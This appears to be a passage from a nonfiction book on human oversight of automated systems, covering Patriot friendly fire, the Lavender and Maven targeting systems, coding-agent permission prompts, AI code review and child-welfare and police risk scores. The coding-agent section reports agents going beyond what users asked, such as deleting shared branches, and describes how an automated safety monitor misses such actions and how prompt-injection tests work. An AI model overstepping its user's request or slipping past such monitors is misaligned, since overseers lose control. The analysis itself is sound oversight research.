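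The crew could have held fire, but everything they could see supported firing. The computer had assigned the symbol using criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. These criteria were so broad that an ordinary descent towards an airfield met them. The computer had already counted the missing transponder reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so what looked like a second piece of evidence was part of the first. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

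The crew was missing two other sources of information that might have helped. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. They could reject the computer's classification, but it was also their main evidence of what the target was.

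Commanders then tried to get a second look at each target. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

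The officer had approved the shot without knowing it. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What the reviews concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days. The board thought a "largely automatic" protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for airspace full of friendly aircraft.

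Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were wrong, an error rate of about 18%. Measured against all 41,000 flights, the rate was one wrong engagement per 20,500, which makes the software seem very reliable. The number of engagements is small, but the 18% rate is closer to what a crew needs to know when deciding whether to stop a shot.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. The Army admitted in a briefing that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of other air traffic, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley reports that the Army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications but did not substantially lengthen their training.

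Hawley doubts that training could fully solve the problem. An Army general had asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to think that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

Israeli intelligence officers said the time pressure in Gaza came from commanders who wanted more targets. *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call, draws on interviews with six unnamed officers. They said an AI system called Lavender had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

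Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. One of them, "B.", called this a peak and said the number depended on where the army set the threshold.

About two weeks into the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names. They found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt its results without examining the intelligence behind each name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human" apart from his stamp of approval. (The estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill was a separate step.)

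Officers checked that the target was male because the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. But B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the check could not catch those. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people are wrongly identified, and 20 of the 100 are women. The officer removes those 20, but 80 of the remaining 980 people are still on the list by mistake. Listening to their voices for longer than 20 seconds would not catch these errors, because all 80 are men.

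The reported 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 people. Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians, according to a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute. But the true number could be well above or below 3,700, because the army measured the error rate on one sample and then, according to B., lowered the threshold on days when it was short of targets. The lower threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Lowering a threshold usually raises the share of mistakes.

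It was also unclear what counted as a mistake. One officer asked whether someone who helped Hamas without a salary was an operative, and another source said the training data had included civil defence workers. Human Rights Watch (2024) criticised the Israeli military's digital tools for relying on faulty data and inexact approximations.

If the officers are right, the army did roughly what the LabWizard pathologists did when they stopped reading comments they trusted. A pathologist could correct a report after a family doctor complained, but a targeting mistake could kill someone, often along with their family.

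The Israeli military, the IDF, rejects this account. Its reply to the Guardian newspaper differs from the officers' claims on almost every point:

| | Officers interviewed by +972 Magazine | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | An AI system that rates how likely people are to be militants | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
| What a listing means | Officers had to treat it almost as an order | It does not confirm that a person may be attacked |
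| Checks on identity | About 20 seconds, to confirm the target was male | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed limit for junior militants, at first up to 15 or 20 | An individual assessment for each target |

Both accounts of the checks could be partly true, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. The two sides contradict each other more directly about what Lavender is. The IDF says it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But +972 obtained a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli commander described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He also stressed that people made the final decisions.

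Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The officers' accounts are hard to reconcile with one another. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the army reportedly did not approve wide use of Lavender until about two weeks into the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the Israeli systems.

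### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used AI to help select targets in its 2026 war with Iran. Its main system, Maven, began in 2017 as a way to search drone footage. Maven now combines data from satellites, sensors and intelligence reports, proposes targets, and recommends weapons. The software company Palantir runs it, and as of spring 2026 operators could query it in ordinary language through Anthropic's Claude.

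At the start of the campaign, US forces struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, according to a Pentagon statement cited in Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a think-tank estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). By the 32nd day, the Trump administration claimed to have struck 11,000 targets.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in remarks broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. If 50 people worked 40-hour weeks, each target in 2003 took about 52 hours of work. One person handling 2,000 targets in two weeks would have about five minutes for each, even on 12-hour days, which leaves little time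 to investigate anything. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he was talking about planning rather than final approval.

The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an Army targeter who was sceptical at first but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. Manson says that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. A commander who later approves a strike may believe that the targeter has checked the target.

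This is one person's experience, and the published figures do not show how typical it was. They include the number of targets, but not how many people reviewed them, how long the reviews took or how many proposals the reviewers rejected. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

The most serious known mistake was a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed more than 170 people, most of them children. In March 2026 it was unclear whether AI had played any part, and Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was investigating. A former senior defence official told the Financial Times that the school might have been on target lists for years and that someone should have flagged it. If so, the mistake was a stored fact that nobody had rechecked, like the pharmacist's wrong answer about Drug K. A commander could have caught it only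 with newer information about the building.

Faster targeting could in principle protect civilians by giving commanders better information. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early use of the technology in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after its introduction, though the rise alone does not show that the software caused it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

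### What the rules require

The main American policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, was updated in 2023 and requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against very fast attacks are exempt from that review.

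Patriot had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined the phrase, that it had little effect on how the Army built or used the system, and that a "warm body" at the controls could satisfy the requirement.

A ban on fully automated strikes would be just as easy to satisfy on paper, because a strike isn't fully automated if a targeter clicks "accept", even without looking. Anthropic demanded that the Pentagon not use Claude for fully automated strikes, but that condition alone would not make a targeter look before accepting. The dispute was ending their arrangement by April 2026.

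Countries have discussed international rules for lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will develop it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. In a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations, and the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

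But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists accused Russia, the United States and other military powers of preventing stronger language. Even a binding treaty might not cover Maven or Lavender, because the talks are mainly about weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Both systems, as their users describe them, propose targets to people.

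### Approving the shot or setting the rules

Critics of fast approval argue that a person with a few seconds and no independent evidence cannot change the outcome when the machine is wrong. The Tornado's loss and the officers' account of Lavender support this. Others, including the US government in the UN talks, hold that people can exercise judgment earlier, when they write the rules of engagement, choose which kinds of target a weapon may attack, and test the weapon.

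Patriot's record against ballistic missiles is good evidence for exercising human judgment before an attack begins. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the requirement effectively stopped Patriot from defending against them. Luckily, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was protecting. A commander who limits automatic fire to a well-tested class of missile probably has more useful control than an operator who must approve each shot in seconds.

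But people can also make bad decisions in advance. The British inquiry blamed the Tornado's loss partly on the broad criteria in Patriot's computer and on weak rules of engagement. Narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, might have saved the aircraft even if the Patriot crew had no more time to decide. Hawley reports stories of near misses in 1991 and similar incidents in later tests, but these warnings did not lead the Army to fix the problem in time.

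If the officers are right about Lavender, people made the most important decisions before anyone looked at a particular name. They chose the training data, set the threshold and fixed the number of civilians a strike could kill. People exercised real control through those decisions, and those who made them bear more responsibility than an officer whom the army told to check only for a male voice. But a rule written in advance cannot establish who is carrying a phone on a given night. The officers also said that bombs sometimes hit houses when the target was not there, because nobody had verified his location in real time.

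Judgments made in advance can therefore replace individual approval better when the targets are incoming missiles than when they are people in their homes. There is also usually more time to review a strike on a home. About 100 analysts working 12-hour days could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 names in a month. This would have delayed many strikes, but the army could also have reduced the work by choosing fewer targets.

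## Coding agents that ask permission

The published figures on Maven do not include how many targets its users refused. Coding agents are better documented, because the companies that sell them can log every approval and refusal. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and concern its agent, Claude Code, which until August 2026 normally asked its user before changing a file or running a command. Users approved nearly everything, and Anthropic has since cited this as a reason to let software give most of the approvals.

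### From a request to a prompt

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that read files, change them, run commands or fetch web pages. Suppose a developer asks one to fix the way a website displays dates:

1. The model writes a tool call, a structured request for a single action, such as opening a file.
2. The program around the model compares the call with its permission rules. Reading a file changes nothing, so the program allows it.
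3. The model receives the file's contents and requests an edit. No rule allows the edit, so the program pauses and shows it to the developer.
4. The developer approves the edit, refuses it, or approves it and tells the program not to ask about such actions again.
5. The program makes the edit and returns the result to the model, which makes its next request, perhaps to run some tests.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent by default needed approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). This is a strict human-in-the-loop arrangement. The main burden on the developer is probably having to stay available, because the agent stands idle until somebody answers, so the developer can't start a long task and leave. Reading the prompts is probably a smaller burden, since 200 prompts at ten seconds each take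 33 minutes.

The developer has more information than Cigna's directors did, because the prompt shows the exact command. But a command can look right even when the agent has misunderstood the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A developer reviewing that command would have to check where the branches were as well as whether they were old.

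### What "don't ask again" stores

Developers soon tire of approving the same test command, so many tell the program to stop asking. The program then stores a permission rule, a pattern that covers many commands besides the one the developer approved. Later commands that fit the pattern run without a prompt.

| Approval | What the person confirms | Where it applies | What a later reviewer can find |
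|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor's answer in MYCIN | A fact about one patient | That patient's consultation | The answer in the patient's record |
| A new rule in TEIRESIAS | An if-then rule | Later patients who meet its conditions | The rule, its author, the date and the reason |
| A correction in LabWizard | An exception to a rule | Later reports that meet its conditions | The rule and the case that prompted it |
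| "Don't ask again" in a coding agent | Permission for a kind of command | Later commands that fit the pattern | A line in a settings file |

Unlike the first three approvals, which settle what the system will conclude, a permission rule settles only what the agent may do without asking. The agent still chooses the action. If a developer allows all programs written in the Python programming language, the agent can write a new one and run it, so the developer has approved programs that did not exist when they gave permission.

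Such broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of people actively using the command-line version in June 2026 had written a standing rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. Almost half of users had given up most of their control over commands if these are shares of all users, or about a quarter if they are shares of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission prompts switched off.

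A user can later delete a rule from the settings file, and a company's administrators can set a policy for everyone. But the file doesn't record why someone wanted the rule, and the rule stops the prompts that might have led its owner to reconsider it. The pharmacist's mistaken "no" about Drug K lasted for years for the same reason.

### What users approve, and what they miss

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to the August announcement. The increase is a little surprising because standing rules remove prompts that users consider harmless, so users should refuse more of those that remain. The agent may have improved, or users may have become less careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures in the same way.

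Both figures show only how often users refuse. To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them use the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was false, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

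They refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a second language model that judges the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many similar requests. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, so late in a session the testers seem to have done little better than refusing prompts at random, though the comparison is rough because the two groups are different people.

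Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may never have expected a prompt to matter. They were working on somebody else's project, and a developer protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, and it didn't publish how many harmless commands the testers refused. But somewhat more careful users would not have closed the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

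The testers would have added little as a second check. The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, so using both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

### Watching instead of approving

A kinder interpretation is that experienced users supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the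 user.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions is evidence for this, since users who had stopped caring would have little reason to interrupt more. But a new user can correct the agent by refusing a prompt, whereas a user who has turned prompts off has to interrupt, so the total amount of correction may not have increased. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

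Many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. About 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they interrupted about 3% of turns to correct or inform the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same figures less favorably, saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Neither account shows how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

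Watching also works better against a bad approach, which the user can stop after losing only a few minutes of work, than against a file deletion, which may happen before anyone can react. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch, but the longest 0.1% had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, and few people will watch for that long.

Users still reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of the plan rejections must be matters of taste. But together with the experiment, the difference suggests that users keep paying attention to whether the agent is doing the job they wanted, but largely stop checking whether a particular command is dangerous.

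### Asking about fewer things

Developers can instead run the agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and decide in advance what it can reach. The agent can then work without asking permission, and the protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing a bad command. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Anthropic gives no figures on how much damage sandboxes prevent.

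Another option is to ask only about consequential actions. In Anthropic's autonomy study, only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by customer-built agents appeared irreversible. A person who approved only those would see 8 prompts for every 1,000 actions. But someone or something has to identify those eight, and in this sample a language model rated the actions.

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first tier, which runs without review, covers reading, searching and actions allowed by the user's narrower standing rules. The second covers edits inside the project, which also run at once and which the user can review and undo later. An automated check screens everything else, including shell commands and web requests. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to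 decide.

Anthropic tested an early version of the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the check treated that as standing approval even though the user had not selected "don't ask again".

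Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every prompt carefully. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, because its data suggested that few people read the prompts that carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

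The evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment's. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample left out every session the system hadn't flagged. If the system flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than under manual approval, auto mode would look safer than it was.

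Anthropic also paid for an outside test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts against its newest models in auto mode succeeded. But without auto mode's protection, only 0.09% succeeded, fewer than one in 720, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode helped.

The advantage of plan approval is that the user makes one decision before work begins, when changing direction is easy. The 39% rejection rate shows that people use this opportunity. But a plan only describes the work, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat it as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. A plan to "remove outdated test data" may be sensible, but the user who approves it still doesn't know which files the agent will treat as outdated.

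### When the finished work arrives

Removing permission prompts also moves work to a later stage. Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. Anthropic says that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The people who no longer approve each command, or their colleagues, have more finished code to review.

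In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests each, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

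The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The table applies the study's percentages to a company that started with 1,000 pull requests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewed by a person | 890 (89%) | about 2,110 (68%) |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 390 (39%) | about 650 (21%) |
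| Not reviewed by a person | 110 (11%) | about 990 (32%) |
| Reviewed by AI | 190 (19%) | about 2,600 (84%) |

People did more reviewing in total, including about two-thirds more reviews with comments, but the number of changes that no colleague looked at grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. A silent approval can follow careful reading, but the median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewers had more to read for each approval.

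Careful review didn't get faster either. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from first edit to merging before the surge, and at least 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank because more changes skipped this kind of review.

Despite all this, the usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. Developers who made AI-labelled changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence that the company's software didn't suddenly get worse.

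It is much weaker evidence that the remaining review was working. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality if reviewers have become lenient. Somebody has to notice a fault before a change is reverted, so the revert rate has the same weakness as LabWizard's edit rate. The revert rate is also a share of a growing total, and reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold with AI use. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

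The figures may have stayed flat because human reviewers never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, because automated review caught the faults instead, or because the faults have not been found yet. The company could learn more by planting known faults or rechecking a random sample of the unread changes.

This company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, so other companies may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did, but this gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Among projects active throughout, it fell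 only to 40%.

Open-source projects vary more. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merges almost nothing without review. Projects that skip reviews skip them for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes, which looks like an informal version of tiered approval. In the sample for *On Autopilot?* (2026), however, most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review, and contributors who didn't own the code got less scrutiny than core members.

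### A million lines in 11 days

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and wrote its first version in a programming language called Zig. In May 2026 he supervised a project to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Nobody could have reviewed the project line by line in the time it took. Anthropic had bought Bun, and Sumner used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

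Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. About 64 copies of Claude translated it over 11 days, together writing around 1,300 lines a minute at the busiest point, and the resulting pull request added more than a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, a fairly careful pace, one person would need 2,500 hours to read them, or more than 60 working weeks. To finish within the 11 days, Sumner would have had to read about one line every second without sleeping.

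Sumner instead concentrated on the instructions and the process. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should translate into Rust, and read the resulting guide himself. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began interfering with one another's unfinished work, so he had the instructions changed for all of them. For most of the 11 days he watched the output for problems. When he found one, he tried to fix the process that had produced it rather than the individual error.

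Tests replaced most of the checking that people would otherwise have done by reading the code. Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions, each specifying a result that the program should produce. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions and show that the two behaved alike in a very large number of situations. MYCIN's builders had used their library of old cases for a similar purpose.

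Tests can still miss a fault in a situation that nobody thought to test, so at least two other copies of Claude reviewed each agent's work. They were told to assume that the code was wrong, and they saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, so that it couldn't sway them. Auto mode's check uses the same precaution. In one case the reviewers found that the program would release the same piece of memory twice, although the code had passed the Rust compiler and looked plausible. But the reviewers and authors were copies of the same model and may have missed some of the same faults, as NELL's programs did. The old tests were more independent, because they existed before the translation began.

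The result seems to have held up. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that the rewrite fixed 128 bugs and that using the model cost roughly $165,000. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found signs that the new version was already running inside Claude Code on millions of devices. Such wide use gives serious faults many chances to appear, though it doesn't prove that the code is sound.

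Sumner knew the original program well, and the old version supplied a correct answer for nearly every test. Few projects give a supervisor that much help. When a developer asks for a new feature, there is no old version to compare it with, and the agent may write the tests as well as the code. If the agent misunderstood the request, it can write the same mistake into both, and every test will pass. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

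## Studies of whether reviewers catch a machine's errors

Anthropic could calculate its testers' catch rate because it had planted the dangerous commands itself. An office that reviews real proposals seldom knows which ones were wrong, so much of the evidence on human review covers only how often people agreed with the machine. In a Pennsylvania child-protection office, a software fault produced wrong risk scores in real cases, which let researchers study how staff responded to errors. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Trained professionals have often done worse in experiments that deliberately gave them bad advice.

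### Allegheny's faulty risk scores

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where call workers decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records about the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home, and another estimates the chance that somebody will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", though a worker can decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

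Some of the tool's database queries returned zero when the family had a record, so it calculated some scores from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right.

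| Reports after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, recalculated score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, other reports | about 30% |

Workers declined to investigate 43% of the reports that were labelled "mandatory" by mistake, compared with 34% of all reports with the label. They therefore caught mistakes only a little more often than if they had declined the same number of labelled reports at random. If one label in five was a mistake, workers also declined about 32% of the correctly labelled reports. They may have had good reasons, since a high long-term risk doesn't mean that a particular call was serious.

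Workers did better when the score was too low. They investigated about the same share of reports that should have carried the "mandatory" label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later decisions support the workers' judgment. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

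De-Arteaga and colleagues think this happened partly because workers could open the records that the tool had misread, and had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable second source to check. A worker who relies on the call and the records will also tend to get a wrongly scored case right without suspecting the score. The worker still has real control in such a case, because the outcome differs from the one the tool proposed. The workers weren't simply ignoring the tool. After it was introduced, they still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but the share they investigated among those that deserved the "mandatory" label rose from 58% to 71%.

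The study has two weaknesses. It counts a score as wrong if it differs from the recalculated score, but the recalculated score may itself be a poor guide to what will happen to the child. Also, some scores changed because staff had updated the case, for instance by identifying a different adult as the perpetrator. If investigations led to some of those updates, the reports that workers chose to investigate would have higher recalculated scores, making the workers look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such updates to matter less than the fault.

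In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran an earlier study of Allegheny on data that the county had corrected. They again found that the tool alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than the workers did. The study compared outcomes between groups, so it doesn't show how many individual errors the workers caught. According to research summarised in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the call workers had little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. Their distrust may have protected some families from inaccurate scores, but it could also have led workers to dismiss accurate ones.

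The best recent evidence comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool at another American agency. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a risk score (N = 4,681). Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of reports overall. The teams did not simply pick the highest scores, and their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as changes in a family's circumstances.

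The trial shows that people decided better with the tool than without it. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the tool would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because law and practice ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided. They did not measure how often the teams caught the tool's errors, but fewer injuries matter more for a child than how often the team disagreed with a score.

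### Spain's 95%

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack the same woman again. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a form about risk factors such as weapons, threats and jealousy. The system adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines how much police protection she gets.

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), citing a 2014 study, reports that officers left the automatic level unchanged in 95% of cases. The New York Times also found that police accepted the scores about 95% of the time, in an article carried by The Star as *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that officers are handing their own judgment over to the system. That may be true, but a 95% agreement rate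 could result from very good supervision or from none.

Suppose officers raise the risk level in 50 of 1,000 cases. If the system rated 200 women too low, the officers caught at most a quarter of those errors. The share of errors caught can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. A low override rate is therefore worrying only if the system makes many errors, and nobody has published a reliable count of VioGén's errors.

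Spanish officers also influence the score before they see it, because they fill in the form. An officer who believes that a woman is in serious danger may interpret a doubtful answer as a sign of risk and then have no reason to change the result. In Allegheny, by contrast, the tool took its information from databases. The override rate would not reflect any control that Spanish officers exercise through the form, or any carelessness in filling it in.

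The rules also partly explain the 95%. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, so they must leave unchanged any score they think is too high. Each level comes with compulsory protective measures, and Eticas reports that VioGén's designers set the boundaries between levels partly to match the resources available for protection. An officer who raises a woman's level therefore commits police time that may not be available. Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload.

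In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), another New York Times report, published in The Star, describes how the police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Because a low risk is not zero, her death alone cannot establish that the rating was wrong on the evidence available at the time. To estimate how often police catch wrong ratings, specialists could reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the scores.

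The rules for a new version, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) requires the officer to supervise the assessment and adopt the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. But officers still cannot lower the automatic level, only raise it based on signs that the form does not cover. The instruction also abolishes the lowest level, "no risk appreciated", partly because some women with that rating had later suffered serious attacks.

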